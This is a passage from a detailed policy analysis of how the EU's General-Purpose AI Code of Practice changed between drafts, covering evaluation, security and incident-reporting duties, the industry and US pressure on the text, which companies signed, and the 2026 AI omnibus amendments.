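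The reference model is the weak point because it can be any model released before the chapter came out in July 2025, even one that no outsider tested. The company only has to know enough about the model and have no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This loophole matters less as models improve, since a frontier model of late 2026 should easily outscore those of early 2025, but it remains useful for companies that release cheaper models well behind the frontier.

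The chairs narrowed the outside evaluators' task in one respect. The third draft called for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text requires only the evaluations. An evaluator can report that a model gave useful advice on making a toxin in 30 of 100 attempts, but the company decides whether that is acceptable. The final text does, however, require evaluators to be free of financial, operational and management dependence on the company, whereas the second draft asked only for "sufficient" independence. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and requires that evaluators get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

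Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The second draft's indicator had allowed a notification period of 60 days.

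Neither the second draft nor the final text requires evaluators to be based in the EU. The chairs pointed this out in December 2024 because they wanted governments' testing bodies to be able to recognise one another's results. This is sensible when testers are scarce, but a code written partly to give Europe control over foreign models may therefore rely on American or British evaluators to test them.

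### Safety frameworks and risk tiers

Under all four texts, a company describes its general approach to risk in a safety framework and then reports how it applied that framework to each model. The first draft also required the model report to match the documents the company had used for its own decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and that legal departments might require strict approval before staff could study a risk. The chairs removed the requirement and asked companies to explain their reasoning instead.

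The framework divides each risk into tiers. For biological weapons, a model that repeats textbook knowledge might fall in a low tier, and one that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen might fall in a high tier. The second draft required each company to specify a tier it considered unacceptable for each risk. Companies would have used a common scale where possible and followed any guidance from the AI Office on what was unacceptable.

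The final text does not include the common scale. Tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, a company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. But each company sets its own definition of "acceptable" and justifies it to the AI Office, so two companies could follow the code and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

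The chairs also dropped numerical targets. One indicator in the second draft would have had companies aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests for the highest tiers as they spent on their largest project unrelated to safety. Another would have set aside 10% of research hours for exploratory safety work.

An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that fixed percentages of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. This is a good objection, because a company could meet the target by working inefficiently or miss it by building an excellent automated test. The final text instead requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. This better describes what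 a test should achieve, but the AI Office will find it harder to check than a percentage of hours.

Framework reviews became less frequent. The second draft required companies to assess the adequacy of their frameworks at least every six months. The unsigned paper said this would divert safety researchers into writing redundant documents. The final text requires an assessment every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes. Companies still have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, except for models that have not changed or that they are about to replace.

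### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The first draft dealt with this risk only in general terms, and respondents asked for something more concrete. The chairs responded in the second draft by requiring SL3, a level on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at SL3 can withstand well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees. The draft also encouraged companies to go further if they expected attacks by foreign governments.

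The third draft was the strictest. It committed companies to at least SL3 or an equivalent, and to higher levels under conditions set out in its measures. They had to protect training data, code and algorithmic insights as well as weights. A rival who obtained the insights could use them to train a comparable model more cheaply.

In the final text, companies set their own "security goal", which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government. The text defines these outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing tools for cyberattacks, but no access to the company at the start. SL3 covers much the same threat, so the minimum security for model weights stayed in place. The commitment to higher levels was dropped, although companies must also consider other attackers they expect. For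 a frontier developer, those should include foreign intelligence services.

Other parts of the duty became weaker. The final text no longer lists algorithmic insights among the things to protect. The second draft called for "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party", while the final text calls for regular outside reviews "as appropriate" when a company's own expertise is inadequate. A company can also replace most of the listed safeguards with others that achieve the same purpose, which largely addresses the complaint in the unsigned paper that the security measures were too prescriptive.

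Models that are less capable than at least one freely downloadable model are now exempt altogether, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing them. Developers of open models also benefit, because Mistral, for example, has to protect a model such as Large 4 only until it publishes the weights.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The second draft explained what a report should contain but set no deadline. Respondents had welcomed the duty and mainly wanted to know what counted as an incident and how to report it. The chairs told companies to focus on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and left breaches of fundamental rights off that list.

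The final text sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

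The reporting deadline starts as soon as a company reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. If it learns on 1 March that its model probably helped attackers shut down a power grid, it has to send a first report by 3 March, barring exceptional circumstances. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final text requires it to keep its records for five years, up from at least 12 months in the second draft.

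This duty grew stronger and clearer. Its main weakness is that a company with poor monitoring will learn of incidents late. To limit the problem, the final text requires companies to search sources such as police reports, news and research papers for incidents, and to tell customers and users how to report them.

### Whistleblowers

The second draft had a full commitment on whistleblowers. Companies with more than 50 employees would have set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledged reports within seven days, given feedback within three months and protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Most of this repeated an existing EU directive, as several respondents had requested.

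The third draft had a shorter promise. Companies would not retaliate against workers who told the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks, and would inform workers every year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the protections were "seemingly stripped back". The promise was still useful because it covered reports of risks, while the directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer may know of a dangerous ability before anyone has broken a rule.

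In the final text, non-retaliation is only one of seven "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture", along with anonymous staff surveys and leaders who set the right tone. Companies must promote such a culture, and the AI Office could treat retaliation as evidence that they have not. But a company could argue that it satisfies the measure through other examples on the list. The directive still protects workers, but the code adds much less to that protection than the third draft would have.

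### What the public can read

Under the first draft, companies were expected to publish their model reports. Companies objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft allowed them to remove sensitive commercial information or publish a shorter document, such as the model cards many already produced. It still required them to publish something for every model with systemic risk, and its indicators suggested publishing the report within five days of release.

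From the third draft on, companies had to publish safety information only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The final text limits the duty to summaries and exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company can therefore decide that nobody outside it needs the information, and independent researchers who disagree cannot easily show that a report would help them if they have not seen it.

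The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, said the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected that companies would have to disclose only their contact details. This was an exaggeration for the most capable models, because a separate, heavily qualified commitment called on their providers to publish safety information. CAIDP was right that more of the information would go to the AI Office instead of the public.

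The AI Office gets the full reports, but not always before release. Companies had worried that sending them earlier would look like asking for permission, so the chairs made clear in the second draft that the report was due when the model went on the market. The final text lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides a shorter one first, so the Office could lack the complete test results for the first three weeks after a release.

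The final text also lets companies remove information from model reports when national security laws that apply to them require it. If American law classifies the results of tests of a model's nuclear weapons capabilities, the American developer may have to withhold them from the European regulator. The chairs could hardly have asked a company to break its own country's secrecy laws, but the exception limits how much control the EU can gain over some of the most dangerous capabilities by regulating foreign models.

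### Relief for smaller companies

The second draft gave small companies lower targets. For example, they did not have to spend any research hours on exploratory safety work, and they could put one executive in charge of risk instead of appointing a chief risk officer. When the chairs removed the indicators that set these targets, most of the concessions became unnecessary.

The final text lets smaller companies write less detailed reports, use a simpler management structure and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, though it does not exempt them from that evaluation. It also extends the relief to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

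Few companies in either group can afford to train a model above the compute threshold. Mistral's science team alone exceeds the EU's 250-employee limit for a medium-sized company. The "similarly safe or safer" exception may help European developers more, because it depends on the model rather than the company's size. A developer that stays behind the frontier can use the exception to avoid some external testing and publication, but it needs a reference model that it knows well, which in practice will often be one of its own.

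### The four texts compared

The last column compares the final text with the second draft, which was the first to set out most duties in detail.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four; discrimination is an example to consider | Weakened |
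| External evaluation before release | Sufficient independent testing | If the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Unless the model is sufficiently safe | Unless it is similar to a reference model or no evaluator is available | Stronger and more precise, but limited to testing |
| External research after release | Required, with little detail | Protection for researchers; access to released models | Companies assist outside assessments | Free access, including to versions with few safeguards | Survived; more precise |
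| Risk tiers | Framework with an unclear structure | Common scale where possible | Criteria set in advance | Measurable tiers that each company sets | Survived, without the common scale |
| Review of the framework | Required, with little detail | Every six months | Required | Every 12 months, or sooner after major changes | Weakened |
| Security | No specific level | SL3 | At least SL3, with higher goals | Own goal, covering insiders and non-state attackers | Minimum survived; other parts weakened |
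| Incident reports | Required, with little detail | No fixed deadline | Without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days | Stronger and more precise |
| Whistleblowers | General protection | Reporting channels and no retaliation | No retaliation; yearly notice | Examples of good practice | Weakened |
| Publication | Model reports | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Where necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Weakened |
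| Smaller companies | General principle | Lower targets | General principle | Simpler reports and management; help from the AI Office | More precise; covers more companies |

### Which complaints succeeded

Companies often presented their objections as a defence of innovation. Meta called the second draft a threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that signing the code could put a company at a disadvantage. In the second draft's explanations of its safety commitments, the chairs instead justified their changes by citing unclear terms, a shortage of testers, paperwork and the limits of the Act. They also mentioned the burden on small companies, but did not argue that Europe would fall behind the United States or China.

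The unsigned paper in the German register made specific requests, which can be compared with the final text. The chairs dropped the percentages of engineering hours, made reviews less frequent and allowed more flexibility on security. They rejected several larger requests. The paper called it unreasonable to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, but the final text still requires all three. It also proposed that companies evaluate the model alone and leave finished products to other rules, but the final text still requires them to test the model with the tools and software they plan to combine it with.

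Complaints about workability were therefore more successful when they concerned how to carry out a duty than when they challenged the duty itself. The main exception is discrimination, where the chairs removed the compulsory assessment instead of finding a better way to do it. The chairs also had a reason they did not give in their explanations, which was that the code was voluntary and would have little effect if the largest companies refused to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

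A person at a non-profit organisation who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies' resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In the second draft, companies had to make reasonable efforts to assess whether datasets from other suppliers complied with copyright law. In the third, they only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about those datasets. A ban on using models to infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

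The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said the new copyright section kept the earlier core measures in a "simplified and clearer form". The structure was simpler and clearer, but asking a supplier about a dataset is a weaker duty than checking whether the supplier had the right to sell it. The unsigned paper had proposed that the chairs delete the dataset measure because companies would have to "demonstrate proof of compliance". Google's and Microsoft's papers contained the same phrase, so either one of those companies wrote the unsigned paper or the wording circulated more widely.

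## What pressure was applied before the code was published and signed?

While the chairs were redrafting the code in early 2025, the US government, American technology companies and European business leaders pressed the Commission to soften or postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission abandoned a separate law on AI liability and published the code ten weeks late, but it refused to postpone the rules themselves. Most of the large developers then signed the code, including some that had criticized it, but Meta did not.

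### The Paris summit

In January 2025 the Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, which set out how it would act on Draghi's report and promised companies less paperwork. Governments and technology executives met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began with a summit on safety. Gulf Times reported that on the first day President Macron promised Europe would simplify its rules and "resynchronise with the rest of the world". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for "tech sovereignty", said she agreed with industry that Europe had too much overlapping regulation.

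The next day, US vice-president JD Vance (2025) said in *Remarks* that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. His examples were the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection. Adamson and Madhani (2025) noted in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* that he had previously linked American commitments to NATO with Europe's treatment of Elon Musk's platform X, so European governments had reason to think the warning concerned security as well as trade.

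In her speech at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit, Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act partly on competitiveness grounds. She said that it gave companies one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national sets, and that safety was in the interest of business. She also promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion.

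Macron and Virkkunen made their promises the day before Vance's speech, so the speech cannot have caused them. But President Trump had already scrapped his predecessor's AI rules, and Gulf Times reported that this had increased the pressure on Europe to regulate more lightly. At this stage, the example of American deregulation probably mattered more than American threats.

### The withdrawn liability law

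On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm involving AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's two main tools. A court could order a company to hand over technical documentation once a claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved fault and the other elements of the case, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the harm, unless the company rebutted this.

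If recruitment software automatically rejects an applicant because its underlying model is biased, she can hardly prove what went wrong, because she cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model. The proposed directive would have helped her. The EU's revised product-liability rules now include software but probably would not help, because they cover injury, property damage and data loss but not purely financial loss. However, the proposed directive also had a large gap, as its preamble suggested that it did not apply when a recruiter made the final decision on the software's advice.

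The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the AI liability rules was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP. But Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that the Commission wanted to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that she denied the Commission was responding to pressure from the Trump administration.

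Some evidence supports the official reason. The Parliament committee responsible for the internal market had called the directive premature and unnecessary. But according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Poland, which held the Council presidency, wanted to keep working on it, so the Commission gave up before governments had seriously tried to agree. Axel Voss, who had just started work on the proposal as Parliament's lead negotiator, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

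The withdrawal did little for competitiveness. Companies still face 27 national systems of liability law, and Verfassungsblog concluded that the decision affected victims more than businesses. The withdrawal also removed a possible second way to enforce safety standards, because courts could have used the AI Act's duties as a benchmark for fault. The Act itself gives individuals little more than a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation.

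### Objections to the draft code

A week before the summit, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code's second draft went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable" and that Meta would not sign it as it stood (Euronews, 2025). Google's Kent Walker called the code a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Virkkunen offered some reassurance, telling the *Financial Times* that the code would limit reporting to what existing rules required. The chairs were formally independent, but after the interview they knew what the responsible commissioner expected.

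Lawmakers who had helped shape the Act pushed in the opposite direction. In late March, two weeks after the third draft made discrimination an optional risk, they warned the Commission against weakening the Act under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, Fortune (2025) reported.

In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to say that they should not adopt the code in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). The mission called the code excessively burdensome. It also asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act unless American concerns were addressed, according to a person quoted in The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* describes the letter as a démarche,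 a formal diplomatic request.

The Commission said it would not back down on implementing the code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, but it missed its deadline of 2 May for the final version. An AI Office official quoted by Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, blamed the delay on requests for a longer consultation. American companies were trying to improve the code even though their government wanted to stop it. The official said they were still "very proactive" in the drafting and had not pulled back since the change of government in Washington. The Commission had an interest in saying so, but the companies' later signatures support the claim.

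The US government did not publish its letter, so it is hard to link particular changes in the final code to American demands. The letter's main request failed, and the letter may even have made a pause more difficult, because any delay would have looked like letting Washington decide when a European law applied.

### European companies ask for a pause

The next request for a delay came from the heads of large European companies. On 3 July, a week before the final code came out, they published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin within a month. According to TipRanks, Kaplan later counted 44 signatories, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Bosch. Mistral signed too, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said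 earlier that year that Europe's key problem was market fragmentation and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation.

Most of these companies use models instead of training them from scratch. A pause in Chapter V would have had a downside for them, since it would have delayed their right to information from model providers. But their complaint about uncertainty was well founded, because with a month to go, the Commission had published neither the final code nor its guidelines on who counted as a provider.

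The Commission refused to delay the rules. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "There is no stop the clock" and ruled out a pause or a grace period, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The Commission could not have granted a formal pause by itself because the dates are in the Act, which Parliament and the Council would have had to amend within four weeks.

Regnier overstated the point about a grace period. The Act already gave providers a year without fines and older models two years to comply. The European Commission then added some leniency for companies that signed the code. If a signatory had not implemented every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume it was acting in good faith and help it catch up. The companies did not get the date changed, but signatories got some of the extra time they had wanted.

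### Why refusing to sign was a useful threat

The code needed the largest developers' signatures to have much effect, which gave those companies leverage over its contents. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had made these signatures the "currency" of the code's success. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which campaigns for firm enforcement of the Act.

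A developer that dislikes a duty in the draft code has almost nothing to lose by threatening not to sign while the chairs are still writing, and the threat may get the duty weakened. Once the text is final, signing means doing what the code says, but a developer that refuses still has to meet Articles 53 and 55, explain how its own measures do so, and answer more questions from the AI Office. A developer can therefore reasonably threaten to refuse and then sign.

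Google's behaviour fits this pattern but doesn't prove it was bluffing, because the text also changed between February and July. Nemitz and Oueslati went too far in treating Meta's early refusal as evidence that signatures had little to do with the code's substance. Kaplan had rejected "the current draft", and the day after the final code came out, Meta still said it wanted to study the text before deciding, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

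The Commission could make threats of its own. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official way of assessing compliance. (The AI omnibus has since removed the power to give the code general validity.) They also predicted that American courts might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence if a model caused harm, which is possible but speculative. But if every large developer had refused to sign in July, the Commission would have had only three weeks to replace a text that had taken ten months to write.

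Whether signing benefited a company depended on how the AI Office would treat non-signatories. The Computer & Communications Industry Association repeated its complaint that signatories would be worse off. That would be true if the AI Office accepted less thorough testing from companies outside the code. But the Commission's suggested gap analysis compares those companies against the code too, so a company that refuses to sign may have to do similar work and also show that it is equivalent.

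The Commission reduced the risk of an embarrassing refusal by letting companies sign individual chapters, an option that the AI Office official had said in May was not yet under consideration. Companies keep some leverage after signing because they can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and companies can threaten to withdraw whenever it proposes a stricter text.

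### Who saw the last draft?

On 30 June Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the code. After publication, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, made a similar complaint in a letter, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The members asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant late changes when most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

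They objected that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed and risk assessment and mitigation to be weakened. The texts clearly support the complaint about transparency, since the final code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. They partly support the complaint about risk assessment, since the final code narrowed the work of outside evaluators but made it harder for companies to avoid using them.

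The word "reportedly" suggests that the lawmakers were relying on what others had told them about access. In May the Commission had responded to an earlier complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, telling Euronews that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same ...". That response came two months before the final text, so it does not settle whether providers saw that text first. Under the Act, the AI Office and the board of member states assess the code, so Parliament had no formal right to approve it. The lawmakers' complaint about fairness was reasonable if the companies that would have to follow the code saw its last version but Parliament, which had co-written the law, did not.

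Benifei nevertheless wanted the code to succeed. In a separate statement, he said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had received enough concessions to have "no excuse" for not upholding the code. Industry was also divided. The software association BSA welcomed better protection of trade secrets and more flexibility. The Computer & Communications Industry Association acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures but said the copyright section had worsened.

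### Relief for companies that adapt models

The Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July and helped many of the companies that had asked for a pause. The Act had left open how much a company could change someone else's model before becoming a provider itself. A manufacturer that fine-tuned a language model on its repair manuals could not be sure whether the duties in Article 53 applied to it. The guidelines set the threshold for such changes at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

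The Commission's example of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens shows how generous this threshold is. For a model of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a company that continues the training becomes a provider only after using about 12 trillion more. A bank that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 0.003% of the original computation and would need 12,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

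Developers of small models benefited too. In a consultation paper that spring, the Commission suggested an indicative threshold of 10^22 operations for a general-purpose model, then raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, so it would probably have fallen under the rules with the spring threshold but not with the final one.

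The guidelines helped companies that train the largest models much less. They kept the 10^25 threshold, so Mistral's larger models remained in the same tier as OpenAI's. Exempting ordinary fine-tuning while keeping the threshold was a sensible response to the competitiveness argument, because thousands of European companies adapt models, few train large ones, and the exemption does not reduce testing of the original model.

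### Who signed

On the day the guidelines appeared, Meta announced that it would not sign the code. Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission named 26 signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

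| Company | Earlier position | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Called the code a "step in the wrong direction" in February | Signed |
| OpenAI | Said in July that it was studying the text | Signed |
| Mistral | Asked for a two-year pause in July | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Opposed a compute threshold in 2023 but accepted tiers | Signed |
| xAI | – | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
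| Meta | Called the second draft unworkable in February | Refused |

The list of signatories later grew and then shrank. An earlier version of the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies plus xAI. By September 2026 it listed 21 plus xAI. AI Studio Delta had joined and no large developer had left, but eight little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they did not develop general-purpose models.

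Besides Meta, the most important companies that did not sign are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies whose open models many European companies can run on their own servers. The code therefore covers most of the American models that Europeans depend on but hardly affects the main alternative to them. Chinese providers that sell in the EU have the same legal duties as Meta.

### Was the code unworkable?

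The signatures are good evidence against the claim that the final code was unworkable. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all accepted the whole text, and so did Mistral, which has far less money. Which companies signed matters more than how many, because most of the 21 signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, with enforcement about to begin, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code.

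xAI's choice is especially informative. It accepted the chapter with the most demanding work, including external evaluation and incident reports, and declined the ones on transparency and copyright. If the safety duties had been impossible to carry out, xAI could have left out that chapter instead.

But signing only committed companies to follow the code, and they had reasons to sign even if they expected trouble with some measures. They could count on the AI Office to be patient at first, and they could leave later. They also gained a place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code. It held its fourth meeting, on safety and copyright, on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The signatures are also little evidence about the second draft, which Kaplan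 called unworkable. The chairs had since removed the numerical targets and made the security measures more flexible, so he may have been right about parts of it.

Meta's better argument, which it made in February and again in July, was that the code went beyond the Act. For example, Article 55 does not say who must test a model, while the code usually requires outside evaluators. But a voluntary code may ask for more than the law does, and a company that objects can refuse to sign, as Meta did. The objection was a reason for Meta not to sign, but it does not show that the duties would stop anyone from developing AI in Europe.

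Meta has kept developing frontier models without signing the code. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that Meta's obligations in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights. That is true only of some documentation duties for models that don't pose systemic risk. A model as capable as Meta describes would almost certainly pose systemic risk under the Act, so the open-source exemption would not apply. If Meta sells it in the EU, it will have to show the AI Office, by means other than the code, that it has met Article 55.

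By August 2026 Meta had accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

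## What did the simplification law of 2026 change for these models?

The AI omnibus left every duty of model providers in place. Its only amendment to Articles 51 to 56 concerns who assesses codes of practice and what legal force they can have. Most of the law deals with other parts of the AI Act, especially the rules for high-risk systems, which it postponed by 12 to 16 months. That delay matters for general-purpose models because the drafters of the code of practice had counted on other parts of the Act to deal with discrimination.

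### Calls for a delay

Calls for a delay began before business leaders asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. On 6 June, Poland, which then held the Council presidency, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act. Agence Europe covered the commissioner's reaction in *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, asked the Commission before the code was finished to consider amending the Act through an omnibus, a single law that changes several rules at once.

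By September, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their 31 August deadline for the technical standards meant to show companies how to meet the high-risk rules. Many governments had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce those rules. Denmark, the next country to hold the presidency, asked the other governments whether these delays justified a pause, and they were divided, as Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported.

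The Commission held a call for evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts 512 responses, 63% of them from companies and business associations, 9% from NGOs and 2% from trade unions. On AI, respondents argued most about the high-risk rules. Some businesses wanted a year without penalties, and others wanted to postpone the rules by 6 to 24 months until the standards were ready. Many small companies asked for guidance and subsidised assessments instead of changes to the law.

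Almost all the NGOs opposed a delay. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil-liberties group Liberties wrote that calls for a delay "must be rejected out of hand". Other NGOs worried that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

Several large companies and associations, especially from outside Europe, also asked the Commission to revise the threshold for models with systemic risk.

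### Competitiveness and missing standards

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and justified it partly on grounds of competitiveness. Its staff, citing Draghi's report, wrote that the accumulation of rules "has sometimes had an adverse effect on competitiveness". In the final law, only one of the 47 recitals contains the word. This is recital 21, which begins "In order to enhance competitiveness and innovation" and concerns companies that must comply with both the high-risk rules and EU product law. The recitals contain no argument that the duties on general-purpose models hold Europe back.

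The expected savings are small for a law about competitiveness. The Commission estimated them at €297 million to €433 million in the proposal that the Council of the European Union circulated. Even the higher estimate is less than 0.06% of the extra investment Draghi had called for, which was at least €750 billion a year. The omnibus could still be worthwhile, but it can do little to close the gap with the United States.

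The evidence behind the estimate was also thin. Most of the Act did not yet apply, so the Commission had no reliable figures for compliance costs. It surveyed companies that had pledged to comply early and received 44 responses. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and so did not carry out a full impact assessment, even though the proposal would postpone the largest set of rules in the Act.

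The Commission had a better argument for the delay itself. Companies selling high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and data quality, and without standards they have to work out for themselves what these mean. A fifth of the companies surveyed expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools. But standards are voluntary. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to governments that December, officials confirmed that companies could comply without them and said the Commission was preparing guidelines to fill the gap left by the missing standards. If guidelines can do that, publishing them sooner might have allowed a shorter delay.

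### Fixed dates and a new ban

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies would therefore not have known the starting date far in advance. Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates, according to the comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Denmark also wanted the guidance to come out at least six months before the rules began. Parliament and the Council made the Commission's two deadlines the fixed starting dates, which gave companies certainty and ruled out an earlier start.

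Spain used the negotiations to propose a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported it and wanted the ban to cover child sexual abuse material too. Finland objected that new bans could delay the omnibus. A delay mattered because the original high-risk rules would start on 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus was in force by then. The presidency of the Council of the EU had already warned governments about that date in a discussion paper.

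Negotiators reached a compromise in early May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to CADE's *EU member states back compromise text revising parts of AI Act implementation*. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The law, which included the ban, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### The one amendment to Articles 51 to 56

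The law's official text replaces only one paragraph in these six articles, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. The Commission can therefore no longer extend the code to companies that did not sign it, such as Meta, but it keeps a separate power to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

The new paragraph also changes who assesses the code. Previously the AI Office and the board of member states assessed it together. Now the Commission assesses it and must take "utmost account" of the board's opinion. National governments have therefore gone from joint assessors to advisers. If the AI Office revises the code, a government that thinks the new version is too strict or too weak will have less power to stop it.

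The duties in Articles 53 and 55 survived unchanged, as did the definition of systemic risk and the threshold of 10^25 operations.

### What changed around the models

The table compares the original Act with the Commission's proposal and the final law.

| Subject | Act of 2024 | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | Apply from August 2025 | No change | No change |
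| Systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office can supervise them | AI Office alone supervises them, except in regulated products | Same, with more exceptions |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
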